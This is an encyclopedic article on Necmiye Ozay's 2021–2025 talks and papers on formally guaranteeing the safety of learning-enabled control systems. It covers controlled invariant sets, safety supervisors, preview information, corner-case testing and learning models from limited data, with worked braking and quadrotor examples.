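# Necmiye Ozay's public talks on guaranteeing safe behavior of learning-enabled systems

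## The talks and how a safety supervisor works

Necmiye Ozay is a control theorist and a professor of robotics and of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Michigan. According to ELLIIT's speaker page, *Necmiye Ozay*, her research interests include hybrid dynamical systems (machines that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car changing gear), formal methods (techniques for proving mathematically that a system does what it should) and system identification (estimating a mathematical model of a system from its recorded inputs and outputs).

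Since 2021 she has drawn on all of this work in lectures on how engineers can guarantee that a learning-enabled system behaves safely. A learning-enabled system is a machine in which at least one part, such as perception or decision making, learned its behavior from data. Self-driving cars are the usual example. The guarantee is formal, meaning a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated requirement whenever stated assumptions hold. Much therefore depends on the assumptions.

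### The talks, 2021 to 2025

Two of the talks date from 2021. One was at KAUST, a Saudi university, which published the abstract as *Safe autonomy with imperfect information* (2021). The other was part of Caltech's online *Control Meets Learning Seminar* (2021), where the calendar entry gives the title only as "TBA".

After that, Ozay gave the lecture "Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems: State of the Art and Future Challenges" at Boston University (*CISE Seminar*, 2022) and again a year later at Michigan State University (*Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2023). A cyber-physical system is a physical machine controlled by computers. The abstract on a Penn State seminar poster (2023) ends with the same sentence as this lecture's, so that talk was probably the same one or closely related.

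This lecture was also the only confirmed keynote. In November 2022, the U.S. National Science Foundation held a meeting in Arlington, Virginia, for the scientists it funds in this field. CPS-VO's *2022 CPS Principal Investigators' Meeting Program Agenda* (2022) schedules Ozay's hour for 8:45 on the second morning. CPS-VO's *Formal Methods for Cyber Physical Systems* provides the abstract and an attached PDF, and the webcaster TV Worldwide lists a video.

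A few days earlier she had been an invited speaker at a workshop in Linköping, Sweden. The workshop was the main event of a five-week program that the research network ELLIIT ran from 18 October to 18 November 2022. The program's theme was hybrid AI, which combines models that people derive from knowledge of a system with models that machines learn from data. About twenty visiting scholars took part, including Zexiang Liu, a Michigan doctoral student and co-author of Ozay's.

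The most recent entry is a talk in Denver at the American Control Conference workshop *Interplay Between Machine Learning and Set-Based Identification & Control* (2025). The schedule lists the talk under "University of Michigan", and Ozay is the only Michigan speaker on the program.

| Date | Title or subject | Venue and kind of talk | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Safe autonomy with imperfect information | Talk, KAUST | Abstract |
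| 21 April 2021 | "TBA" | Online seminar, Caltech | Calendar entry |
| 7 April 2022 | Formal Methods for Cyber Physical Systems | Seminar, Boston University | Abstract |
| Late October to early November 2022 | Hybrid AI (theme of the workshop) | Invited workshop talk, ELLIIT, Linköping | Article and photographs |
| 9 November 2022 | Formal Methods for Cyber Physical Systems | Keynote, NSF meeting, Arlington (CPS-VO) | Abstract, PDF, recording |
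| April 2023 | Closing sentence as in the formal-methods lecture | Seminar, Penn State | Abstract on a poster |
| 19 April 2023 | Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems | Seminar, Michigan State University | Abstract |
| 7 July 2025 | Data-driven computation of robust control invariant sets with concurrent model selection | Workshop talk, American Control Conference, Denver | Abstract |

Also in 2025, she spoke at a robotics workshop about learning rules and preferences from people.

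### Why good average performance is not enough

According to the abstract of the traveling lecture, advanced sensing, learning and decision-making modules give a car or an aircraft better information but can also be unreliable. KAUST's abstract gives the example of a vision algorithm that unexpectedly fails to detect an obstacle. Such an algorithm may find nearly every obstacle in its test set and still miss the next one, with no warning that this image differs from the others. More generally, *Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that today's complex models come with no safety guarantees for their predictions.

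Even a thousand independent drives without a crash are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a crash in about every 330 drives, and that calculation assumes that the test drives resemble later ones. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that testing can often reveal only the presence of failures, never their absence. They add that the usual machine-learning remedies, such as estimating a model's uncertainty or detecting unfamiliar inputs, make failures rarer but give no strict guarantee. Nobody can verify a controller in advance while it is still learning, because nobody knows yet what it will do.

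The remaining option is for a monitor to watch the learned part while it runs and step in before it does harm. The hard part is stepping in early enough, because a car that is a meter from a wall at highway speed can no longer avoid hitting it.

### Invariant sets and the supervisor

To say exactly when it is too late, one needs a model. A dynamical system is a rule that takes the present state of a machine and yields the next one. The state is a list of numbers sufficient for the prediction; for a car approaching an obstacle, the gap and the speed will do. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled invariant sets*, a paper with Ozay and Paulo Tabuada of UCLA as co-authors, work with linear systems in discrete time:

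x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew

Here x is the current state, x⁺ is the next state, u is the input the controller chooses, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, with only its bounds known. A, B and E are fixed matrices. The requirement is expressed as a safe set, which contains the permitted combinations of state and input.

Ozay's lecture covers verification, correct-by-construction synthesis, and falsification. Verification uses a model to check whether every trajectory a finished controller could produce meets a requirement. Correct-by-construction synthesis computes a controller from the model and the requirement, along with a proof that it is correct. Falsification searches for a situation in which a system breaks its requirement.

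The central object in the synthesis work is the controlled invariant set. This is a set C of safe states such that, for every x in C, some permitted input u keeps Ax + Bu + Ew in C whatever value w takes within its bounds. (It is sometimes called a "robust" controlled invariant set to stress the disturbances.) Many safe states belong to no such set. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s toward a wall one meter away is in a safe state because it has not crashed, but no input can prevent the crash.

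A safety supervisor sits between another controller and the machine and uses such a set to check the controller's inputs. The machine has to start inside C. At each time step, the other controller, which the paper calls the nominal controller, proposes an input. The supervisor computes where that input would take the machine under every disturbance the model allows. If the next state is certain to be in C, the supervisor passes the input through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes an input that keeps the state in C, which the definition of C guarantees is available. The machine is therefore still in C at the next step, and by the same argument it stays there forever. The proof doesn't depend on how the nominal controller works, so that controller could be a neural network, a human driver or a random number generator.

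The car approaches a stopped obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/10 meters to stop, so the invariant set contains the states where the gap is at least v²/10 meters. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m. Suppose the gap is 43 m, the supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds, and a learned controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

One step of this acceleration would bring the car to 20.2 m/s with 40.99 m left. It would then need 40.80 m to stop, which leaves 19 centimeters to spare, so the supervisor allows the step. The learned controller then outputs the same command again. This second step would bring the car to 20.4 m/s with 38.96 m left, but the car would need 41.62 m to stop, so the supervisor overrides the command and brakes.

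The car is still inside the set when the supervisor refuses the request. A supervisor that tested only the present state would have allowed the request, and a tenth of a second later a collision would have been unavoidable. Even under full braking, the car would have reached the obstacle at about 5 m/s. With full braking instead of the refused request, the car slows to 19.7 m/s with 38.995 m left and needs 38.81 m to stop. The margin is still 19 centimeters because full braking reduces the gap and the stopping distance by exactly the same amount, which is enough to prove that the set is invariant.

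Full braking is also slightly harder than necessary. Any deceleration of at least about 4.54 m/s² would keep the car in the set, and a supervisor designed to interfere as little as possible would use that minimum.

The example also shows that the guarantee depends on its assumptions. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the supervisor would have approved a state from which the car could not stop in time. Designers can prevent this by building the set for the weakest braking they are prepared to assume, but the supervisor then intervenes earlier. Misjudging the gap can cause a similar failure, which is why Ozay covers imperfect perception in separate talks.

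The word "supervisor" appears in Ozay's papers but not in the abstracts of her KAUST talk, CPS-VO keynote or Denver workshop talk. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), including Ozay, computed controlled invariant sets to find corner cases, the rare situations in which a system is likely to fail, and added that the same set can serve "as a supervisor" for the design under test. Anevlavis and colleagues have a section on the "supervision of a nominal controller". The KAUST and keynote abstracts refer instead to control synthesis, and the Denver abstract to set invariance, though she may have used other terms in the talks themselves. Other research groups have different names for the device. Könighofer and colleagues call it a shield, or more precisely a post-shield when, as here, it overwrites an action the learner has already selected.

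### Why the set is hard to compute

For the car, one line of algebra describes the invariant set. The general method starts with all safe states and removes every state from which no permitted input leads back into the set under all disturbances. Some of the remaining states may have depended on those just removed, so the method repeats the check on the smaller set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the maximal controlled invariant set.

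Anevlavis and colleagues point out that this procedure scales badly with the number of state variables and is not guaranteed to stop. With a grid of 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 cells to check, and the twelve variables of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) give 10²⁴. Describing the set with linear inequalities, as a polytope (a bounded shape with flat faces), avoids the grid, but each round then has to eliminate the input from the inequalities. This operation, called projection, takes a lot of computation and may leave a set with thousands of faces. Stopping the procedure early does not give a usable set either. In the paper's comparison, a standard toolbox was still running after several hours on systems with seven or more variables, and the intermediate set it had reached was not invariant, so a supervisor could not have used it.

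### Asking for a plan instead of a set

The four authors found a way out because a supervisor never needs the whole set at once. It only needs to determine, for one state at a time, whether the machine can stay safe forever from there. A plan, meaning a sequence of inputs that keeps the machine safe forever, is enough to show that it can.

Infinite plans are awkward to handle, so the paper considers only plans that end in a loop. Such a plan, which the paper calls a lasso, has τ free inputs followed by λ inputs that repeat forever. The car's emergency stop is a lasso in which the car brakes fully for about forty steps and then stands still forever.

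The next step is a standard change of variables, available for every controllable linear system, that makes some power of the matrix A zero (A^ν = 0). After ν steps, the starting state has no influence, and the current state depends only on the last ν inputs and on recent disturbances. If the inputs repeat, the states they can lead to also repeat from some point on. Checking the plan for all future times therefore requires only ν + τ + λ checks.

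The smallest interesting case has two variables and no disturbance, with x₁⁺ = x₂, x₂⁺ = u and ν = 2. If a plan holds u constant, so that τ = 0 and λ = 1, the state moves from (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, u) to (u, u), where it stays. Checking that these three states are in the safe set therefore covers all future time, and a state belongs to the invariant set if a single number u passes all three checks. With disturbances, one first shrinks the safe set by the largest deviation they can build up, then makes the same checks.

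All these checks are linear inequalities in the state and the plan together, and "closed form" in the paper's title means that one can write them down at once, without rounds of elimination. The representation is "implicit" because it describes pairs of a state and a plan. A single projection would turn it into an ordinary set of states, but the supervisor doesn't need that. At each step, it solves a small optimization problem to find the input closest to the nominal controller's input that still leaves some valid plan under every disturbance. The machine does not have to follow this plan, which serves only to prove that the machine can still stay safe. The next step can use a different plan.

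The method is much faster. Without disturbances, it computed the implicit set in under half a second for a system with 200 state variables and 400 safe-set constraints, and in about 5 seconds for one with 100 variables and 10,000 constraints. It is slower with disturbances, and the reported experiments go up to 20 variables.

Speed would be worth little if the sets were tiny, because a supervisor with a tiny set interferes all the time. So the authors measured volume against the maximal set, for systems small enough that the maximal set was computable:

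| State variables | Lasso plans, τ = 4, λ = 2 | Ellipsoid method | Low-complexity polytope method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 45.69% | 42.43% |
| 4 | 100% | 14.41% | 3.69% |
| 6 | 100% | 3.89% | 0% (a single point) |

These figures are for systems without disturbances. With disturbances, lasso plans still reached 97.91 percent at six variables. The paper also shows theoretically that, without disturbances, the set approaches the maximal one exponentially fast as τ grows, provided that the interior of the safe set contains an equilibrium, a state at which some constant input can hold the system. In an example where this condition fails, the only equilibrium is at a corner of the safe set, and the method finds only that point even though the maximal set is the entire safe set.

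Large disturbances are a more practical concern. A lasso plan is fixed in advance and has to work under every possible disturbance, whereas a real controller can respond to disturbances as they occur. In a test with four variables and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the method recovered 98.1 percent of the maximal set when disturbances stayed within ±0.20, 91.8 percent at ±0.25, and 10.5 percent at ±0.30. At ±0.35 it returned nothing, although a controlled invariant set still existed. As long as the model holds, any set the method returns is invariant, so a failure leaves the engineer with no supervisor rather than an unsafe one.

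### Two trials of the supervisor

The paper reports a test of the idea on a small Crazyflie quadrotor flying in a space four meters by four meters and one meter high. The quadrotor's dynamics are nonlinear, with twelve state variables, but a known reformulation turns them into a linear system with nine. The nominal path led straight through obstacles. With the supervisor switched on, the quadrotor swerved around them and reached its destination, though its maneuvers were visibly more aggressive while the supervisor was active. Because the obstacle layout was known beforehand, it was practical to use the explicit set here, and the projection took several seconds.

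A simulated ground robot had the harder task of crossing unknown terrain, with a map that grew as its laser scanner detected more. The supervisor needed a new invariant set every time the map changed, which is not feasible with the elimination procedure. The robot reached its target after 78.6 seconds and stayed within all its limits; without the supervisor it broke the speed limit after 1.2 seconds. The paper cites the average computing time of 2.87 seconds per step as a sign of efficiency, which is fair for a changing, irregular region, but the robot's control step was 0.1 seconds. A simulation can be paused during the computation, unlike a moving robot. Könighofer and colleagues count an immediate decision among the basic requirements for any such enforcer, since it cannot halt the world while it computes. The researchers had already replaced the full free region with its ten largest boxes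 to reduce the computation, and they expected a C++ version to be faster than their MATLAB code.

In both trials the nominal controller was a conventional feedback law. The proof also covers a neural network in that role, but the paper does not show how often a supervisor would have to override the network or how much this would reduce its performance.

The methods described so far also assume that the matrices and the bounds on the disturbance are given. Ozay's Denver talk started from experimental data instead. According to the American Control Conference abstract, the method fixes the general structure of the model, including how uncertainty enters it, and uses the data to determine which models of that kind are admissible. Each admissible model includes its own description of the uncertainty, and the method uses these models to approximate a minimal robust invariant set. The supervisor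 uses a maximal set, but here a smaller set is better because the smaller the region in which a controller can hold a vehicle despite disturbances, the more precisely the vehicle can track a target. The abstract announces a demonstration with a lane-keeping controller on a real autonomous vehicle at Mcity, the university's test facility, and mentions "several open problems" without naming them.

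## Talks on formal methods and imperfect information, 2021 to 2023

The supervisor described so far has exact information about the machine's state. A real car has to estimate its state with cameras and learned detectors, and two of Ozay's lectures concern how this affects the guarantee. She gave "Safe autonomy with imperfect information" at a KAUST robotics conference on 1 April 2021. The other is the formal-methods lecture that she repeated in 2022 and 2023. The poster for her Penn State seminar on 13 April 2023 has the same title, so that seminar belongs to the series too, as does an online seminar for METU, a university in Ankara, where she added examples of robots learning from demonstrations.

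Both lectures start from the idea that sensing and learning modules can inform a machine, sometimes even about the future, but can also mislead it. A controller that relies on them completely will fail when they fail, while one that ignores them loses information that could let it act less cautiously. The design has to allow for both, so the KAUST abstract lists controllers for "information imperfections or predictions", followed by methods for generating corner cases. The later lecture keeps control synthesis and corner cases, puts more weight on scalability, and adds the role of data. Neither abstract names a paper. The papers discussed below are by Ozay and her co-authors on the listed topics, and the talks may have drawn on others.

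### When an obstacle goes unseen

In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s needed 40 m to stop. Suppose its vision system can miss an obstacle for up to half a second. At a steady 20 m/s the car covers 10 m in that time, so the obstacle must be at least 50 m away when it first comes within the detector's range. For a speed v and a detection delay of up to T, the minimum distance is vT + v²/10.

A supervisor can brake only for obstacles that have been detected, but it can limit the speed to what the detector's range allows. If the detector reaches 40 m and never misses an obstacle, 20 m/s is safe. If it can miss an obstacle for up to half a second, the safe speed falls to about 17.7 m/s.

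The calculation also depends on a steady speed. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the blind half second, the car travels 10.25 m, reaches 21 m/s and then needs another 44.1 m to stop, so the required gap grows to more than 54 m. The designer must either accept the larger gap or have the supervisor block acceleration whenever an unseen obstacle could be that close.

Missed detections after the first sighting matter less if the obstacle is parked, because the car can subtract the distance it has since traveled from the last gap it measured. A moving obstacle is harder, since the region where it could be grows for as long as it stays undetected. The supervisor then needs an input that is safe for every state the system could be in. This is easy for braking, because the smallest possible gap is always the worst case. Lane keeping may have no single worst case, because if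 the car could be near either the left or the right line, steering away from one makes things worse if the car is actually near the other.

The half second is itself an assumption, and average detection rates are weak evidence for it because misses come in clusters. The fog or glare that spoils one frame is usually still there in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that runs at ten frames per second and misses one frame in ten would miss all five frames in a given half second only about once in 100,000.

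### What preview adds

Sensors can also provide information about what lies ahead. A camera can detect a bend before the car reaches it, and a laser scanner on a wind turbine can measure a gust before it hits the blades. Control engineers call this advance information preview. In the model, the bend and the gust are disturbances. Without preview, the supervisor has to be ready for every disturbance within the bounds at every step. Preview gives it the next few disturbances in advance, so it has to allow for the full range only after those.

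In *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control*, Liu and Ozay (2021) define p-step preview as knowledge of the current disturbance and the next p − 1. They add these p known disturbances to the state, which turns a controller with preview into an ordinary controller for a larger system. The usual definition of a controlled invariant set then applies.

They prove two bounds on that set. More preview never makes it smaller, because a controller can always ignore the extra information. The upper bound comes from an imaginary system in which the controller chooses the disturbances as well as its own inputs. If that controller could not keep the machine safe starting from some state, no amount of preview will make that state safe.

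One of their examples has a single state variable, and simple numbers show what the theorem means. Let x⁺ = 2x + u + d, where the input u lies between −2 and 2, the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1, and x has to stay between −3 and 3. Left alone, x doubles at every step. Their formula puts the edge of the safe region at 3 − 2/2ᵖ:

| Steps of preview | States that are safe if the coming disturbances are favorable | States that are safe whatever is coming |
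|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 1 |
| 3 | −2.75 to 2.75 | −1 to 1 |

With one step of preview at x = 2, the controller knows the next disturbance. If it is −1, the strongest correction brings the state to 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, where the controller can keep the system safe whatever disturbances follow. If it is +1, the same correction leaves the state at 3, and the system stays safe only if every later disturbance is −1. A supervisor with preview can therefore accept x = 2 when the next disturbance is −1, while one without preview must always reject it.

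The last column, which also follows from their formula, is the same in every row. In this system, preview does not help against the worst sequence of disturbances, but it lets the supervisor recognize when that sequence is not coming and so override the other controller less often.

In other systems, preview helps against the worst case too. Liu and Ozay consider a chain of ten variables in which a value enters at one end, moves one place per step and picks up a disturbance at each place. Every variable has to stay between −1 and 1. Without preview, the value can pick up ten unknown disturbances, so each can be at most 0.1 in size. With six steps of preview, the chain tolerates disturbances of up to 2/9, or about 0.22. Further preview does not raise this limit, because the controller chooses only one starting value, and nine disturbances of that size in the same direction would carry it across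 the whole permitted range.

For chains of this kind, with a separate limit on each variable and no limit on the input, the paper proves that the safe set stops growing once the preview is as long as the chain. In the one-variable example, however, each further step of preview halves the remaining gain, which never reaches zero.

That halving is typical of a much larger class of systems. In *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, Liu and Ozay (2023) compare the states that can be kept safe with p steps of preview against those that can be kept safe with unlimited preview. They call the distance between the two sets the safety regret and prove that, for linear systems, it shrinks exponentially as p grows. The proof requires bounded, convex limits and, roughly, an equilibrium inside those limits rather than on their edge. It also requires that a controller could stabilize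 the system if it chose the disturbances as well as the inputs. Some conditions are necessary, as an example from the 2021 paper shows. If x⁺ = u + d, with x and u between −1 and 1 but d between −5 and 5, the safe set is empty for every length of preview.

Exponential decay is useful because preview makes computation harder. Each known disturbance adds at least one variable to the system, and invariant sets are already hard to compute with few variables. The 2023 paper therefore includes an algorithm that uses only the original variables to look for the point where the gains end. For a car keeping its lane at 30 m/s with preview of the road's curvature, the gains ended after 7 steps, and the calculation took just under ten minutes. They ended after 10 steps for a walking robot that knows in advance where its weight should rest, and after 4 for a wind turbine with preview of the wind speed.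 Because these are steps of three different models, they can't be used to compare how many seconds of preview each machine needs.

The 2021 paper also has a simulation in which a supervisor monitors a conventional lane-keeping controller. Liu and Ozay picked a starting state that was safe with five steps of preview but outside the safe set without it. The car stayed in its lane with preview but left it at the second time step without preview. Since they chose the starting state to show this difference, the simulation shows that such states exist, but not how often a driver would meet one.

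Both papers assume that the preview is correct. In the one-variable example, a supervisor that accepts x = 2 because the preview shows a disturbance of −1 will almost certainly fail if the disturbance is +1. In 2021, Liu and Ozay named noisy preview as their next problem. *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control* (Liu, 2024), a dissertation Ozay supervised, has a section on uncertain preview and still lists the subject as future work. The dissertation also covers warnings of a change between operating modes. In one example, a cruise control's sensors detect a new road grade shortly before the car reaches it.

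### Letting the environment play against the controller

Computing an invariant set can be treated as a game in which the controller chooses inputs to keep the machine safe and the environment chooses disturbances to make it fail. The controller has a winning strategy from any state inside the maximal set, but the environment can force a failure from any state outside it. So far the solution of this game has been used to build a supervisor, but an engineer can also use it from the environment's perspective to find corner cases.

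In their 2018 case study on autonomous driving, Chou and colleagues drew starting states from the boundary of an invariant set, where a safe response exists but leaves little room for error. In the braking example, one such state is a car traveling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40.5 m. A controller that waits a tenth of a second before braking fully will hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s. Random tests would seldom reveal this failure. If the starting gap is equally likely to be anything between 40 and 240 m, only one test in 400 begins within half a meter of the boundary.

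The environment must also choose which disturbances to apply during a run. Once the state has left the maximal set, the solution of the game gives a sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. While the state is still in the set, no sequence is certain to cause failure, because a perfect controller could resist all of them. For this phase, the researchers used optimization to look for disturbances that would reveal the flaws of an imperfect controller.

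They applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and to lane keeping. It produced failing runs for three classical designs (proportional, proportional-integral and model predictive controllers) and for an open-source driving package written for real cars. Proportional controllers respond to the current error, and proportional-integral controllers also respond to the accumulated error. Model predictive controllers plan several steps ahead and replan at each step.

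A failure that begins inside the invariant set is informative, because some other controller would have avoided it. But the share of failing runs would be a poor estimate of the risk on the road, since the tests deliberately start from difficult states. The method also needs a set close to the maximal one, because the boundary of a much smaller set lies among states that are easy to handle, and tests started there would reveal few failures.

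Sensor errors give the environment a second way to win. Suppose the true gap at 20 m/s is 41 m and the distance reading can be off by 3 m. The environment can make the sensor report 44 m. A controller that relies on this reading will wait another tenth of a second before braking, and by then the true gap is 39 m and the car can no longer stop in time. This can happen even though every reading is within the sensor's specification and the braking rule would have worked with the correct distance.

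*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches for combinations of noise and disturbance that make a control system fail. The setting is "gray-box" because the model of the machine is known but the controller may be entirely unknown. The controller must be memoryless, meaning that it reacts only to the current measurement. It therefore responds the same way to two states that produce the same reading, even when they need opposite responses. The algorithm found failures that random simulation has difficulty exposing, and it shows how imperfect information contributed to them. Yang and Ozay also extended it to models that do not quite match the machine and to systems with a camera in the loop, which had to reach a goal within a fixed time while avoiding dangerous states.

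### Open challenges for certification

Ozay planned to end the formal-methods lecture with "some thoughts on challenges and interesting future directions", but the abstract on CPS-VO does not list them. Her papers hint at what they might be. Besides noisy preview, Liu and Ozay mention machines with several disturbances that sensors can detect different lengths of time in advance. A car's sensors, for example, may detect a bend much earlier than a gust of wind. Liu adds nonlinear systems, for which fewer of the results hold.

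Solving these research problems would still not be enough to certify a car. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as keeping risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, below a level that society accepts. In many industries, the manufacturer argues this in a safety case, a body of evidence that the safeguards work in the environments the designers anticipated. An invariance proof can be part of that evidence, but the manufacturer still has to show that the brakes, the road and the detector behave as the proof assumes.

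Existing standards already distinguish the two kinds of failure. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers situations in which every part works as intended but the task exceeds what the system can do. ISO 21448 applies when a camera works but its detector overlooks a pedestrian in fog, which is also the kind of failure that is hardest to bound.

### Is the proof only as good as its assumptions?

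Learned perception poses a serious problem for formal guarantees. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees for such systems. Engineers can check ordinary software against a specification, but nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, and the networks are too large for current verification tools anyway. Failures are also so easy to find that a perfect network seems unlikely. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues propose statistical guarantees instead, based on the probability that the network errs on an input drawn from the conditions of actual use. If those conditions change, for instance when a car trained in Arizona moves to a foggy coast, that probability changes too.

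Part of the reply is that the proof leaves much less unproved. With a supervisor, engineers have to show that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and that the detector never misses an obstacle within range for more than half a second, but they no longer have to show that a neural network drives safely in every situation. These claims are specific enough to test and to serve as requirements for the people who build the detector. For example, if the detector's range is 60 m and the car drives at a steady 20 m/s, the detector can miss an obstacle for one second and the car can still stop in time.

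The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. If all the assumptions hold on 99.9 percent of trips, the car violates its safety requirement on at most one trip in a thousand, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. The combined guarantee is statistical and can be no stronger than the evidence for the assumptions.

That evidence requires a lot of data. The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector breaks its bound no more often than that would take about 27 million independent trips without a violation.

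Designers can also assume less, which makes the supervisor intervene more often, but even a wide bound cannot cover a kind of error that nobody anticipated.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), of the University of Illinois, show how the approach works with a real detector in simulation. They start from a perception contract, which specifies, for each true state, a set of readings the detector may produce, chosen so that the controller stays safe with any of them. While driving, the car has only the reading, so they reverse the contract to find every state that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states.

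They tested the correction on 45 cruise-control scenarios in which two standard networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for detecting lanes, had led to safety violations. It prevented the violation in 33 of them, or 73 percent. In the corrected scenarios, the car took only 2.8 percent longer on average to complete its task, so the method did not improve safety simply by making the car drive very slowly.

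Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the reversed contract did not always contain the true state. They had learned the contract from data with another neural network, which is not guaranteed to be right. As the objection predicts, the protection failed where the assumption about perception was false. The experiment also relies on experts to list in advance the conditions that matter, such as rain, fog and lighting. The contract does not cover conditions missing from the list, so the car would need another way to detect them.

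## Talks on learning from limited data, 2021 to 2022

A supervisor needs a model of its machine, which an engineer often has to estimate from measurements. These measurements can be scarce, as when a rover on unfamiliar ground or an aircraft with a damaged wing has to keep steering while it learns how it now responds. Half of Ozay's main lecture on this problem covers learning a model from a finite amount of data, and the other half covers learning safety rules from a few demonstrations.

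Ozay gave the lecture *Learning models and constraints with limited data* (2021) in Caltech's online seminar. She repeated it in 2022 at UC San Diego, at Oxford and in a Montreal seminar. GERAD, a research center there, lists a YouTube recording of the Montreal talk. In an earlier version, *A fresh look at some classical system identification methods* (2020), she planned to cover the demonstrations only "if time permits". Her ELLIIT workshop talk in November 2022 returned to the first half of the lecture, and its slides, *Sample complexity analysis of input/output model identification* (2022), contain the mathematics.

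### From measurements to a model

Sensors rarely measure a machine's whole state. Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, therefore work with a model that has a hidden state x and a measured output y:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

y = Cx + Du + z

Here u is the input, w is a random disturbance, and z is sensor noise. The lecture is mainly about the Ho-Kalman algorithm, which dates from 1966 and recovers the four matrices from the machine's impulse response. The impulse response is the series of outputs that a machine at rest produces in response to a single unit of input, and its terms are D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on.

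For example, a machine with one state variable, A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0 has the impulse response 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The algorithm takes the first term as D and arranges the others in a Hankel matrix, in which each row starts one term later than the row above. Here the rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). The second row is half the first, so only one row is independent. The number of independent rows equals the number of state variables. Moving every entry one time step ahead gives the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.125), which form the original matrix multiplied by 0.5, the value of A.

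For larger machines, the algorithm uses a singular value decomposition to split the Hankel matrix into two factors. The top rows of one factor give C, the first columns of the other give B, and comparing the original matrix with the shifted one gives A.

If noise changes the third nonzero term from 0.25 to 0.3, the rows are no longer proportional and the machine appears to have two state variables. The singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern, change from 1.25 and 0 to 1.26 and 0.04. An engineer can discard the 0.04 as noise only after establishing that noise could have produced it and that it isn't a weak part of the real machine.

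Even perfect data determine the matrices only up to a change of coordinates, because many choices of internal variables produce the same outputs. A safety limit on a sensor reading still carries over to the learned model, but a limit on an unmeasured quantity, such as the stress inside a wing, may not correspond to anything in it.

### How much data is enough?

Classical theory shows that such estimates converge to the truth as the data become infinite. A supervisor needs to know how wrong the estimate can be today. Suppose 100 measurements of a car's brakes give an estimate of 5 m/s², correct to within 0.5 m/s². The supervisor must then assume 4.5 m/s². If the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of measurements, more data would help as follows:

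| Measurements | Possible error, m/s² | Gap required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 44.4 m |
| 400 | 0.25 | 42.1 m |
| 1,600 | 0.125 | 41.0 m |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 40.4 m |

Four times as much data halves the error. The first 300 extra measurements shorten the gap by more than two meters, while the last 8,400 shorten it by about 60 centimeters. With perfect knowledge the gap would be 40 m. Without an error bound, the engineer would have no basis for choosing a gap. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) uses Oymak and Ozay's bound in this way, to design a controller that tolerates the remaining error.

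To obtain the bound, Oymak and Ozay apply random inputs to the machine, record one uninterrupted run and cut it into N overlapping windows of T steps. They then estimate the first T terms of the impulse response, collected in a matrix G, by least squares. With high probability, the estimate Ĝ satisfies

‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ [(σ_z + σ_e + σ_w‖F‖) / σ_u] · √(N₀/N)

In this formula, σ_u is the strength of the random inputs, σ_z that of the sensor noise and σ_w that of the disturbances. The factor ‖F‖ measures how strongly disturbances affect the output, and σ_e accounts for the machine's unknown state at the start of each window. N must be at least N₀, which is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to T times the combined number of inputs, outputs and state variables. The machine must start at rest and be stable, meaning that the effect of any input dies away. The inputs, sensor noise and disturbances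 must be independent and Gaussian.

Neighboring windows share nearly all their data, so they are far from independent. The proof shows that the error still falls at about the rate that independent measurements would give.

A more detailed version of the theorem gives the contribution of sensor noise as 8σ_z√(Tp + m) / (σ_u√N), for p inputs and m outputs. With 18 response terms, three inputs, two outputs and noise a quarter as strong as the input, this is 0.15 after 10,000 windows and 0.015 after a million. However, the minimum sample size includes a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The theorem therefore shows how the amount of data needed grows, but an engineer can't use it to calculate how long a particular aircraft must fly.

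Recovering the matrices weakens the guarantee. Oymak and Ozay bound the error in B and C, in suitable coordinates, by 5√(n‖Ĥ − H‖), where n is the number of state variables and Ĥ − H is the error in the Hankel matrix. The Hankel error falls only as 1/√N, and the bound depends on its square root, so a bound ten times as tight needs about 10,000 times as much data. The actual error may fall faster. The bound applies only once the Hankel error is below a quarter of the smallest nonzero singular value, so a part of the machine that barely affects the output can determine how much data the whole model needs.

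In simulations with five state variables, three inputs and two outputs, the error fell as the run grew longer. Without noise, 18-step windows worked best because they leave less of the old state's effect unexplained. With very little data, estimates improved faster with six-step windows because there were fewer terms to estimate.

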